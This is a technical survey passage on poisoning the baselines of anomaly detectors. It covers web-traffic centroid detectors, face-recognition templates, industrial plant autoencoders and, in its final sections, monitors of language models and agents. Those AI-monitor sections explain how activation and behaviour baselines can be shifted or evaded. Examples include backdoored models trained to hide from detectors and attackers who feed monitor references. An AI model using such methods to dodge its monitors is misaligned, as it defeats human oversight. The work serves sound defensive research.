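An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. The limit rises to 0.11 radii at 10% of the data, 1 at half and 2 at two thirds. This limit, ν/(1 − ν), is also the number of attack points for every honest point, so an attacker who wants to move the centre by 0.18 radii must send at least 18 requests for every 100 honest ones.

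The attacker gains little by continuing after the first few windows. With n = 1,000 and a 5% share, the expected displacement is 0.032 after 1,000 points from both sources combined, and 0.050 after 3,000.

Kloft and Laskov call this a much stronger guarantee than the one for a detector that keeps all its data. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the earlier result lets the attacker supply every new point. If the attacker's share is capped in both cases, the honest data pulls the detector back and balances the attacker's push at the same place. Discarding old data therefore adds no protection, and a detector that keeps everything only takes longer to reach that place.

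The limit applies to the expected displacement, and the actual displacement varies around that value. Kloft and Laskov also bound the variance, which shrinks as the window grows. For a 5% share and a long attack, their formula allows a standard deviation of up to 0.024 radii with 1,000 points in the window, but only 0.0024 with 100,000. An attacker who needs the exploit to pass only once could wait for a favourable fluctuation, so an operator with a small window should leave some margin. Kloft and Laskov's simulation of the formula used 100,000 points, and the centre followed the predicted curve closely.

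Solving for ν gives the smallest share that can bring the centre to a given displacement:

ν = D/(1 + D)

### Suspending updates when false positives rise

The calculation above assumes that the detector accepts every honest request. In practice, as the ball moves, some honest requests on the far side fall outside it. The detector rejects them, which weakens the pull back towards the old centre and speeds up the attack.

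The rejected requests are also false positives, and an operator can count those. Kloft and Laskov propose a limit α on the false positive rate. When the rate exceeds it, the detector restores a safe copy and temporarily stops updating. If honest data are spread symmetrically along the direction of the attack, the expected displacement then satisfies

E(D) ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

When α is zero, the bound reduces to ν/(1 − ν). For a 5% share, that is 0.053 radii. The bound rises to 0.058 with a limit of 0.5% and to 0.108 with a limit of 5%, so a loose limit removes much of the protection.

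The false positive limit keeps an attack from accelerating uncontrollably once honest data start to drop out, but it does not stop an attacker who already controls a large enough share of the data.

### The test on real requests

Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 web requests at a Fraunhofer research institute over ten days and drew 2,950 at random to serve as normal data. For attacks, they used 69 examples of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security, and edited them to resemble the institute's ordinary traffic in other respects. Without poisoning, the detector scored 0.987 at separating attacks from normal requests at false positive rates below 1%, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

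They then trained the detector on 1,000 normal requests, set the radius for a false positive rate of 0.1%, and measured how far outside the ball each exploit lay. The distances ranged from 0.058 to 0.179 radii. By the formula, the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Five exploits would require less than 10%, and the other fifteen between 13% and 15.2%.

These shares are predictions from a measured distance, and Kloft and Laskov checked two of them by simulating the whole attack:

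| Exploit | Distance outside the ball (radii) | Predicted share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions were accurate for both the nearest and farthest exploits. In the simulations, which were part of the test of false positive protection with a 0.5% limit, the attack at 16% still succeeded. With that limit, the formula guarantees safety only up to a slightly lower share, 14.8% for the WebDAV exploit and 5.0% for WebAdmin.

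By the same formulas, the successful WebDAV attack would take about 3,500 requests with a window of 1,000, and about 550 of them would come from the attacker. The institute averages 14,500 requests a day, so the attack would take about five hours if the detector updates after every request.

The analysis overestimates the attacker in one respect, because it allows any point inside the ball even though many of those points correspond to no possible request. Kloft and Laskov accepted this error because underestimating an attacker would be worse. The other assumptions mostly favour the defender.

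### When honest traffic changes

The proof requires honest requests to stay centred on the old mean. That sits awkwardly with the reason for updating the detector, which is that honest traffic changes. Suppose the honest mean moves m radii towards the exploit. Honest points then pull the centre to the new mean instead of the old one, and the limit becomes

E(D) ≤ m + ν/(1 − ν)

If the honest mean moved 0.126 radii towards the WebDAV exploit, an attacker would need only a 5% share instead of 15.2%. Honest change could just as well move the centre away from the exploit and make the attack harder, but an attacker can choose when to try and which exploit to use, and different exploits lie in different directions.

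The experiments could not show this effect because Kloft and Laskov drew the honest requests at random from a fixed pool, which removed any trend over the ten days. The close match between prediction and simulation therefore confirms the mathematics for steady traffic, but it provides little evidence about a network whose traffic changes as much as Abilene's did.

Of the three main assumptions, this one does the least damage if it fails moderately. The attacker's contribution is still at most ν/(1 − ν), and an operator who can estimate ordinary drift can allow for it.

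### When accounts are cheap

The formula limits displacement only if the attacker's share of the traffic is capped, and the detector does not enforce that cap. Kloft and Laskov argue that 5% to 15% of the traffic on a highly visible site would be exorbitantly expensive to generate. Their own site was much smaller, with 14,500 honest requests a day. At that volume, the WebAdmin exploit needs about 840 attack requests a day and the WebDAV exploit about 2,600, and one ordinary computer could send either number.

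An operator could limit each visitor to a normal number of requests, so that an attacker would have to pose as many different visitors. This helps only if such a Sybil attack is difficult. If the attacker can create accounts freely, ν can approach 1, and ν/(1 − ν) then grows without limit. The honest requests are still centred on the old mean, but there are too few of them to keep the detector's centre there.

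Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that many defences tolerate only a tiny amount of poisoned data, sometimes no more than 0.1%, and that an attacker who can post more material or pose as more users may quickly exceed any such limit. They propose setting limits on an attack's timing instead. Its "earliness" is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its "duration" is how long it lasted. An attacker can create a million records in an afternoon but can't make them appear to have arrived last year, as long as the operator logs when each one arrives.

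The defence trains a separate model on each recent stretch of data and takes a majority vote. Suppose there are 25 models, each trained on a different month, and all of them classify an item correctly. An attack lasting six months can change at most six votes, even if it supplies all the data for those months, so the majority is still correct. For such an item, the guarantee covers attacks of up to a year.

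This complements Kloft and Laskov's result, which caps the attacker's share of the data but not the time, because Wang and Feizi cap only the time. Their scheme adapts more slowly, since a real change in honest data must persist through about half the models' training periods before it can change the outcome of the vote. It also fails against an attacker who keeps going for longer than that. Wang and Feizi tested it on classifying news headlines, so how well it works for anomaly detection is still unknown.

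Older models can also screen new data before a detector learns from it, as Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues proposed in 2009. Kloft and Laskov object that an attacker who knows the older models can craft points that all of them accept, and use those points to poison the next model.

### When clean data are scarce

To apply the limit α, the operator needs to know how often the detector rejects innocent requests. Kloft and Laskov could easily measure this in their experiments because they had set aside 500 requests that they treated as innocent. Even so, 0.5% of 500 is 2.5 requests, so a couple of unusual ones could decide whether updating stopped.

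For a live system, they suggest holding new data for perhaps 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate with confidence, before letting the detector learn from it. This provides enough data, but some of it comes from the attacker, who designs requests that the detector will accept. Those requests lower the measured false positive rate. If half the traffic comes from the attacker and the detector rejects 0.9% of honest requests, the measured rate is 0.45%, just under the limit.

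An attacker could also exploit the limit by sending many strange but harmless requests, which could push up the apparent false positive rate and stop the updates. The baseline would then go out of date without any poisoning, and the operator might be tempted to raise or remove the limit. Kloft and Laskov exclude attacks that flood a detector with junk from their analysis.

A checked sample of old requests would avoid both problems, at least until it went out of date. But a successful attack may cause very few false positives even on clean data. In a space with many dimensions, most honest points differ from the mean in directions unrelated to the exploit. For example, an honest request might lie 0.98 radii from the old centre, at right angles to the line towards A. If the centre moves 0.18 radii towards A, the request is √(0.98² + 0.18²) = 0.996 radii from the new centre, still inside the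 ball. Only requests very close to the edge, or on the side away from A, end up outside.

Face recognition is a practical example. Many phones store a template of the owner's face and update it after successful logins, since faces and lighting change. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) tested attacks on such templates with three face-recognition networks and three ways of comparing a new image with the template. One of these measures the distance to the mean, as the web detector does. The simulated attacker wore a series of specially coloured glasses, each making the attacker look less like the owner to the network than the last. Each accepted image was added to the template, until the system accepted the attacker without glasses.

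When the attacker knew which network the system used, the attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts to add an image. Without that knowledge, it succeeded in about 15%. The attacker needed only one photograph of the owner that the system would accept. Error rates hardly changed, because the attacker wanted to be accepted alongside the owner, not to lock the owner out. A rule that stops updates when false rejections rise would probably have missed most of these attacks.

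The templates in these tests kept every accepted image, so the number of images an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the template must move. The attacks still succeeded because that number also depends on n, the number of images already in the template, which is small for faces. If a template is the mean of ten images, ten more can move it by up to ln 2, or about 0.69 radii.

Lovisotto and colleagues instead propose comparing the directions of successive template updates. Poisoned images all move the template towards the attacker's face, while ordinary changes in appearance tend to move it in different directions. Their detector caught more than 99% of attacks after two injected images. When they set it so that misses and false alarms were equally common, both rates were 7% to 14%, depending on how the owner's appearance varied. That is a high rate of false alarms for a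 phone that updates often, though each one only makes the phone skip an update.

The idea should in principle apply to web traffic, since the best attack on the centroid detector also pushes in one direction throughout. The signal would be fainter, though, because the attacker's requests to a server would be mixed with several times as many honest ones, while on the phone the attacker's images arrive one after another.

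### When the monitored system supplies all the data

When a monitor compares a system with its own past, ν is 1 if the system itself is misbehaving or if somebody controls everything it does. All three assumptions then fail. No honest data pull the centre back, the share has no cap, and every recent record the operator might use to estimate false positives comes from the suspected system. The displacement is again D = i/n, which has no limit.

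A stricter rule about which data may enter the baseline restores a limit on how far an attacker can push it, although a loose one. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study almost the same moving mean, with an attacker who watches every update and adapts to it. In their model, poisoned points must stay within a fixed distance of the true mean of the honest data, whereas Kloft and Laskov's attacker need only stay within one radius of the current centre, which the attack has moved.

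The difference matters most when ν is large. If every attack point lies within one radius of the original centre, an attacker who supplies a share ν of the points can move the mean by at most ν radii on average. The limit is 0.05 instead of 0.053 for a 5% share, 0.5 instead of 1 for a 50% share, and 1 instead of infinity when the attacker supplies every point. An operator could impose this restriction by keeping a copy of the original ball and letting the detector learn only from points inside it, but the detector would then ignore honest behaviour that had moved outside.

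Bose and colleagues go further and compute upper bounds, called certificates, on the average harm any adaptive attacker can do in the long run. The certificates cover simple linear classifiers as well as means. In tests on images with 1% to 5% poisoned data, none of the attacks they tried exceeded the certificate. In a simple reward model trained on human ratings of AI answers, they found that a poor choice of training settings made the model much more vulnerable to attack. The certificates still take the attacker's share of the data as given, so they don't help an operator who has no way to limit that share.

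Even a hard limit of one radius would not have protected the web server. All 20 exploits lay within 0.18 radii of the ball, so an attacker who supplied all the data could still have shifted it to include any of them. To stop that, the operator would also have to compare live requests with the original ball, and the moving baseline would then no longer decide what gets through.

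## Industrial plant detectors that retrain on live sensor data

The web-traffic detector represents normal behaviour by a single point, so Kloft and Laskov could calculate how far each new request would move that point. Many industrial detectors use a neural network instead. No simple formula gives the effect of one new reading on a retrained network, and most of the evidence about poisoning these detectors comes from experiments.

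### How an autoencoder watches a plant

Sensors in a plant measure quantities such as water levels and flow rates, and a controller uses the readings to operate pumps and valves. The detector receives the same readings and is often an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short sequence of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reproduce the sequence from them. By training on normal operation, the network learns how readings go together, for example that a tank's level rises while water flows in and the outlet pump is off, so it reproduces normal sequences closely and unusual ones badly.

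At each time step, the detector computes r, the largest reproduction error among the sensors. It finds g, the smallest value of r over the last W steps, and raises an alarm if g exceeds a threshold τ. This means r must stay above τ for W steps in a row, so a brief spike in one reading does not set off the alarm.

The baseline here is the network's weights, and it goes out of date as the plant changes. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) mentions changes such as degrading equipment, updated recipes and shifting environmental conditions. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) cite an experiment in which a test plant drifted so much between two data recordings that a detector trained on the older data was useless until the experimenters retrained it.

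### What one false sensor can teach the detector

Kravchik and colleagues consider an attacker who controls one sensor, perhaps by replacing it or by sending false readings along its cable, but cannot enter the protected network beyond the controller, so the controller and the detector receive the same false reading. If the attacker reports a low level in a full tank, the controller keeps the water running and the tank overflows.

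A detector with a clean baseline would raise an alarm, because the reported level does not fit the other readings. The attacker therefore starts with milder false readings, which the network gradually learns to reproduce as it retrains. The detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so each false reading must pass the current detector. Each false reading must also fit the readings from nearby sensors the attacker does not control. The attacker's share ν is hard to express as one number here, since it can be 1 for the captured sensor and 0 for all the others.

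### Poisoning as two nested optimisations

Let A be the planned attack, T the ordinary training data, V some normal data kept for checking, and P the poisoned sequences. Let L(X, w) be the total squared reproduction error on data X when the network has weights w. The attacker's problem is then:

- choose P to minimise L(A, w*)
- where w* is the w that minimises L(T ∪ P, w)
- subject to g ≤ τ on both P and V

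The second line is the operator's routine retraining, which is part of the attacker's problem because the attacker can influence the weights only through P. The last line requires that neither the poisoned sequences nor normal operation set off the alarm. The error on A only has to be low enough to keep g at or below τ.

The attacker has to retrain a copy of the detector on a candidate P to find out what P would do. Kravchik and colleagues make this possible in their main experiments by assuming that the attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. They defend the assumption by arguing that states sponsor many attacks on industrial plants.

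They tested two methods that both build up P one sequence at a time. Interpolation uses signals partway between normal operation and the planned attack, and moves them closer to the attack as the detector adapts. Back-gradient optimisation traces the training process backwards to estimate how a small change in a poisoned sequence would alter the final weights and therefore the error on A.

### Two studies of one water plant

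The first study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), used records from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The records cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. The researchers chose ten attacks that falsified sensor readings, and their detector monitored the falsified sensor and one related signal.

Most of these attacks were too large to hide, so the researchers also tried smaller versions. Four of the ten then went undetected, at about one third to two thirds of their recorded size. One of the four needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold of 0.2, and halving the threshold to 0.1 stopped it. Adding two more related signals to the detector stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors of this kind "cannot easily be manipulated".

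The 2021 study, which added Biggio as an author, used the same plant and the same two methods and found the opposite. It tried seven attacks against detectors that reproduced sequences of four lengths, for 28 combinations in all. Interpolation succeeded in 25 of them and back-gradient optimisation in 20.

| Sequence length | Interpolation: attacks hidden | Poisoned sequences needed | Back-gradient: attacks hidden | Poisoned sequences needed |
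|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 | 9–11 |

### Do the findings conflict?

Part of the difference comes from the size of the attacks. Most of the recorded attacks in the first study moved a reading well outside the range of the detector's training data. In one, the false level reached 1.81, when the highest training value was 1. The second study measured an attack by the gap between the true and false readings, and its largest gap was 1, the full width of the normal range. A false reading can be that far from the true one and still be a value the plant has often reported.

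Tests on artificial wave signals in both studies suggest that this matters. In the second study, back-gradient optimisation usually hid changes of up to 0.9 when the false signal stayed within the normal range, but only 0.3 to 0.4 when it went above the signal's normal peak. In the first study, neither method could hide any significant change at the peak when the detector worked on short overlapping sequences, as plant detectors usually do.

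The studies also constructed their attacks differently. The SWaT records contain the false readings but not the true levels behind them. In the first study, the researchers worked backwards from each attack to find a starting point for the poison. A real attacker with control of the sensor would know the true levels, so this study may have underestimated the attacker. For the second study, the researchers judged working backwards too imprecise and applied similar changes to normal records instead. This may have made the attack too easy, because records of normal operation do not show how pumps and valves would respond to a false reading.

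The results do conflict on the value of extra sensors. For two of the attacks, both studies tested a detector that monitored the same four signals, with a threshold of 0.2 and sequences of length two. The first study found no successful poison even for much reduced attacks, while the second succeeded with only one or two poisoned sequences. Adding related sensors may still help, but it can't be relied on to stop poisoning. The first study's general conclusion was too strong, though its evidence that readings far outside the normal range are hard to hide still stands.

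### When the plant reacts to the poison

In a working plant, the controller also acts on the poisoned readings, which disturbs the process and changes the readings from uncompromised sensors. Tests on recorded data miss this feedback. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, tested poisoning with this feedback using the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard computer simulation of a chemical plant. The simulated attacker aimed to force a shutdown, but only after finishing the poisoning.

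The attacker needed two additional models, one to predict how other signals would respond to a false reading and one to predict whether the plant would shut down. Using these models, the attacker succeeded in all four attacks, after 4 to 11 poisoned sequences. Without poisoning, the detector had raised 73 to 349 alerts per attack. After poisoning, it raised none for three of the attacks and seven for the fourth, immediately before the shutdown and too late to be useful.

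This is stronger evidence than the tests on recorded data, but the perfect score depended heavily on preparation. The researchers searched extensively for working attacks and trained both models on trial runs in the simulator. A real attacker would need a similarly accurate copy of the plant, because a failed trial on the plant itself could shut it down early. Back-gradient optimisation was too unpredictable to use in the simulation.

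### What made poisoning harder

A lower threshold helped the defender by forcing the attacker to take smaller steps and match the final attack more closely. In one SWaT attack, the reported level of a tank fell slowly. With a threshold of 0.2, one or two poisoned sequences hid this attack at every sequence length. At 0.1, interpolation hid it only from the detector that used sequences of length two. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could be as low as 0.05 on the SWaT data without causing false alarms, so the detectors in their main tests were more permissive than necessary.

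The attacker generally needed more poison when the detector used longer sequences, because each false reading had to fit more of the readings around it. Longer sequences reduced ordinary performance only slightly. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.846 with single readings to 0.828 with sequences of 30.

Using two detectors together, one with short sequences and one with long, looked better still. On artificial signals, an attack of size 0.5 took 8 poisoned sequences against the short-sequence detector, 5 against the long-sequence one and 62 against both together. Attackers were hindered even more by not knowing the detector's design. In the 2022 study, poison designed for an autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a different type of network. It reduced that network's error by a similar amount, though, so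 a slightly stronger attack might have succeeded in some cases.

None of the studies tested an attacker who did not know the retraining schedule. Kravchik and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could estimate the longest likely interval and wait at least that long between poisoned sequences. Waiting would slow the attack. The hardest successful SWaT attack took 39 poisoned sequences with a retraining after each, which would take 39 days if the detector retrains daily but more than three years if it retrains monthly, and ordinary drift could undo the poison in the meantime.

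Time was the main protection in these experiments, which had no equivalent of the web detector's limit of ν/(1 − ν). Given unlimited time, both methods could make the network accept any attack on the artificial signals except those outside the range of values that the network's last layer could produce.

### Fifteen rounds of chronic poisoning

Earlier evidence that small amounts of poisoned data add up comes from network security. In *BEBP*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested "chronic poisoning" on six classifiers, which learn a boundary between examples labelled normal and abnormal. In each round, the attacker added points that the current classifier accepted as normal but were close to the boundary. Retraining on these points moved the boundary further into the abnormal region. The attacker could see the training data and the classifier's decisions but did not know the model type.

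The classifiers began with accuracies of 93% to 99% on Kyoto 2006+, a dataset of real network traffic. Their accuracies fell to 65–93% after five rounds and 41–57% after fifteen. The decline was similar on two other datasets, although some classifiers lost less accuracy there.

Li and colleagues limited the poison to 7% per round. Their procedure adds no new honest data between rounds, so the attacker's share keeps growing. If every addition equals 7% of the training set at that point, the attacker's points make up 64% of the set after fifteen rounds. A steady flow of honest data would dilute the poison.

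The attack also did not have to preserve the classifier's ordinary performance, so an operator who tested the classifier on a fixed reference set would soon notice accuracy falling to 50%. In the plant studies, by contrast, the poisoned detector had to raise no alarms on normal data, so testing it on normal data would not reveal the attack.

### Newer tests and defences

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) used the SWaT records again in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, comparing eleven detectors after mixing attack records into their supposedly normal training data. The best detector on clean data was an autoencoder designed for sequences, with an F1 score of 0.881. Adding attack records equal to 1% of the training data reduced that score to about 0.44. A simpler autoencoder's score fell more gradually, to about 0.57 with 10% added.

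The researchers took the injected records from the same attacks they later used for testing, and the injected and test records were often only seconds apart. The test therefore resembles a case where an attacker adds records of the planned attack to an archive that nobody screens. This is easier than poisoning a live detector that rejects anything suspicious. The researchers also did not optimise the injected records to do harm.

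PCA, the method that failed on Abilene, was among the most stable detectors here and lost at most 0.045. The Abilene attack was designed to distort PCA, whereas Ozbek and colleagues used the same records against every detector. Their ranking can help choose a detector that tolerates contaminated archives, but a highly ranked detector may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in neural detectors of network intrusions by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data. A backdoor makes a model miss attacks that carry a particular trigger, but the model otherwise works almost normally. To find a backdoor, the researchers compare the suspect model's behaviour with that of a separate baseline model. They then clean the data or remove the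 affected parts of the model.

A drift detector may not reveal poisoning as it happens. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a test on detectors for networks of connected devices, the drift alarms did not clearly coincide with the samples whose labels the attacker had changed. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, which studies systems where a drift detector selects unusual files for analysts to inspect. In some cases, an attack that worked on the malware classifier did not work well on the drift detector. An attacker may therefore have to mislead two models that learn different things, as with the paired plant detectors.

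Some detectors store a sample of past records and reuse it at every update so that the network does not forget earlier behaviour. This can slow an attack, but it can also preserve the attack's effects. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a single corrupted entry in this store can affect all later updates.

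Another approach changes how the detector learns. Abedzadeh's dissertation derives training rules that limit the effect of biased data, much as ANTIDOTE did by replacing the variance, and tests them on data from smart energy and water meters. Such rules should help most against records that stand out. The poisoned sequences in the plant studies were designed to keep errors below the alarm threshold, so a rule that reduces the influence of large errors might barely affect them.

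## Monitors that compare an AI system with its own past behaviour

An industrial detector learns which sensor readings normally occur together. A monitor of an AI system can do the same with the numbers inside a language model or with a log of an AI agent's actions. In both cases the baseline usually comes from the system's own past, so how safe the baseline is from manipulation depends on who could influence that past.

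### Distance from trusted activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. To build a baseline, a developer runs the model on a trusted set of inputs, on which somebody has judged its behaviour acceptable. The developer then records the mean μ of the activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each activation and the extent to which each pair rises and falls together. For a new list of activations h, the monitor computes the Mahalanobis distance, the measure that one of the Vivaldi filters applied to network reports:

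D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

For example, a model might have only two activations, x and y, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the trusted inputs, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The formula then becomes D² = (x² − 1.6xy + y²)/0.36. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but D is 2.1 for (2, 2) and 6.3 for (2, −2), because the two activations normally rise and fall together. An alarm that sounds when D exceeds 4 would sound only for (2, −2).

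Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. The trusted set contained easy questions with names from the first group. The detector had to recognise the faulty rule on harder questions with unfamiliar names. Detection by Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors did well on arithmetic but little better than chance on several other tasks with Llama, and none worked for every model and task.

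A trusted set can also be unrepresentative even when it is clean. In one collection of science questions, over 99% of the correct answers in the easy portion were "true", while over 99% in the hard portion were "false". The detectors averaged 0.52 on this collection with Mistral. Johnston and colleagues had not intended the imbalance, but a deployed monitor could easily face something similar when users turn to new subjects.

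In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) planted backdoors in Gemma 2-2B, a small open model, that made it reply with a fixed hostile sentence when the prompt contained a trigger. They gave every detector 313 trusted samples and 4,096 further clean samples for fitting. Their own detector makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects the model's confidence in its answers. If two answers depend on the same internal mechanisms, the changes should affect them in similar ways, so an answer is suspicious if the model's confidence in it does not rise and fall with its confidence in the trusted samples.

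| Trigger | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | AUROC, new detector |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, in a model trained to hide the difference from the detector | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The distance works well for a crude trigger but almost fails for one that the model has to infer. The new detector is much better, but it takes 12 seconds per sample on this model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the distance, and 26 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases that a faster monitor has flagged. The detector also requires people to trust the mechanism behind each reference answer as well as the answer itself, which is hard to do when nobody fully understands the mechanism.

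Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, ran a more practical test by monitoring an agent that served simulated airline and retail customers. They used 64 successful runs out of 660 as the reference and scored each run by its most unusual step, measuring distance from the reference in standard deviations and ignoring correlations. The AUROC was 0.787, but only 0.624 in a separate comparison limited to runs in which no tool had returned an error.

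### Profiles of what an agent does

A behavioural profile needs no access to the model's internals. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's proposal for an internet standard, lists what a profile should contain: the rate of events, the mix of event types, the number of different tools used, the cost of each task and how concentrated payments are among recipients. In its example, a shopping agent makes payments of around $40, nearly always by the same method, and logs about eight events a minute. A burst of $5,000 payments to a new recipient by another method departs from the profile in several ways. Designers can add other measures, such as which data the agent opens and how often it refuses a request.

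To compare two periods, a monitor can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the shares of actions of each type in the two periods, M is their average and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread, then

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

Measured in bits, this is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. *MI9* (2025) proposes a system for governing agents that applies it to tool use and to the order of events. The system keeps a separate baseline for each goal so that a legitimate change of task does not raise an alarm.

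Fernandez also used this measure in the simulated drift described earlier. The share of safe tools fell from 72% in the first 50 steps to 26% in the last 50. The alarm score combined the divergence with a fixed risk rating for each tool, and those ratings account for nearly half of the score's rise. The run is therefore weaker evidence for freezing the reference than it seems, because a monitor with a rolling baseline could use the same ratings. In another simulation, the agent kept roughly its usual mix of tools but passed tasks down longer and longer chains of other agents. A profile of tool use alone cannot detect that change.

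Most of this work consists of proposals and simulations. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that a monitor needs baselines kept across sessions to detect slow drift, and that current frameworks for deploying agents do not provide them. It also notes that a profile of past behaviour does not reveal a dormant backdoor.

### What bad examples do to the reference

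No published experiment or incident appears to show an attacker gradually poisoning the baseline of a working monitor of an AI system. The claims below about such attacks are therefore inferences from the earlier cases and from tests in which researchers themselves added bad examples to a baseline.

Keenan and colleagues ran such a test on an image classifier with a backdoor. When images carrying the same trigger made up 5% of the trusted set, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for one version of their detector and from 0.997 to 0.878 for another. The second version's chance of ranking a backdoored image as more normal than a clean one thus rose from 0.3% to 12%. Images carrying a different trigger made almost no difference, so the poison has to resemble the behaviour it is meant to hide to be effective.

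Naagarajan and Streif found much less harm when they added failed runs to a reference of 21 successful ones. The activation detector's AUROC was still about 0.85 when failures made up 30% of the set, while the AUROC of a detector that compared the text of whole runs fell from 0.857 to 0.753. They explain that the activation baseline averages over steps, and most steps in a failed run look normal. But these were ordinary failures, and averaging would offer little protection against an attacker who chose runs in which many steps resembled the planned behaviour.

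The Mahalanobis distance has a further weakness, which a short calculation brings out. Suppose a share ν of the reference consists of copies of one bad point, originally at distance D. The copies pull the mean towards them, and they also increase the variance in their own direction, which has a larger effect. The point's new distance D′ satisfies

D′² = (1 − ν)D² / (1 + νD²)

With a share of 5%, the distance of the point (2, −2) in the example falls from 6.3 to 3.6, below the alarm threshold of 4. D′ is always less than √((1 − ν)/ν), however far out the point starts. This limit is 4.4 for a 5% share and 3 for a 10% share. The web-traffic detector avoids this problem because its radius is fixed, but a monitor that recomputes its covariance from new data lacks that protection.

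The calculation applies directly to a reference built from unscreened records. If the monitor discards outliers before each update, an attacker has to approach the bad point in stages, as in the attacks on Abilene and the plant detectors.

### Users whose conversations enter the reference

Providers of AI models can build a baseline from their large supply of past conversations. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that uses such a baseline to detect model extraction, in which someone sends a hosted model many queries and trains a copy on the answers. The detector monitors users rather than the model, but its baseline has the same source as one built to monitor the model's replies. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents the query's meaning, then compares the latest 1,500 queries with samples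 of past benign ones, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy.

With a clean reference, the detector flagged 0.3% of benign batches. It flagged 59.0% of batches in which the attacker supplied 5% of the queries, 93.7% at 10%, and 100% at 25%.

If attack queries have already entered the reference, the underlying discrepancy is proportional to ρ − ν, where ν is their share of the reference and ρ is their share of the new batch. With 5% in the reference, a batch with 10% looks about as unusual as a batch with 5% did against a clean reference. The detection rate for the 10% batch should therefore fall from about 94% to about 59%, although this ignores the small effect of recalculating the alarm threshold. An attacker could repeat the process by increasing the share after each update, much like the weekly rises on Abilene.

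The bounded-share result fits this case best because honest users keep adding data, but its limit no longer holds if accounts are easy to create or honest users' interests shift.

An attacker's influence depends on their share of the data the monitor learns from, which can differ greatly from their share of traffic. *LiSA* (2026) describes a guardrail, a filter that allows or refuses requests, whose memory the operator periodically refreshes from sparse corrections reported by users. If only 100 users in a million report anything, an attacker who adds 20 coordinated accounts can supply a sixth of the reports but a negligible part of the traffic. The design limits the damage by keeping the underlying filter fixed and applying broad rules only when enough evidence supports them, but an attacker with many accounts can manufacture that evidence.

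### Operators who approve new normal behaviour

When an agent changes after an update, somebody has to decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable. One approval can admit a change that an outlier filter would have rejected, so the attacker needs neither a large share of the data nor months of waiting. The bounded-share proof no longer applies once a person can make exceptions, because it assumes that every point entering the baseline lies inside the current ball. An approver who tests only ordinary behaviour could also miss the problem, as with the poisoned plant detectors.

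Sharif proposes that operators sign a record of every deployment change, so that a monitor can treat an abrupt shift without such a record as suspicious. The signature establishes who announced the update, but not that the update caused every change in behaviour that day, so an attacker could wait for a genuine update and alter the system's behaviour at the same time.

False alarms put further pressure on the approver. Naagarajan and Streif describe a detector that combines activations, text and tool errors, and that finds 63% of failures while flagging 10% of good runs. They calculate that if 1% of runs fail, only 6% of its flags would be genuine. A reviewer would dismiss about 16 false alarms for each real failure flagged, and might reasonably ask for a baseline that accepts more.

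### When the monitored system writes its own reference

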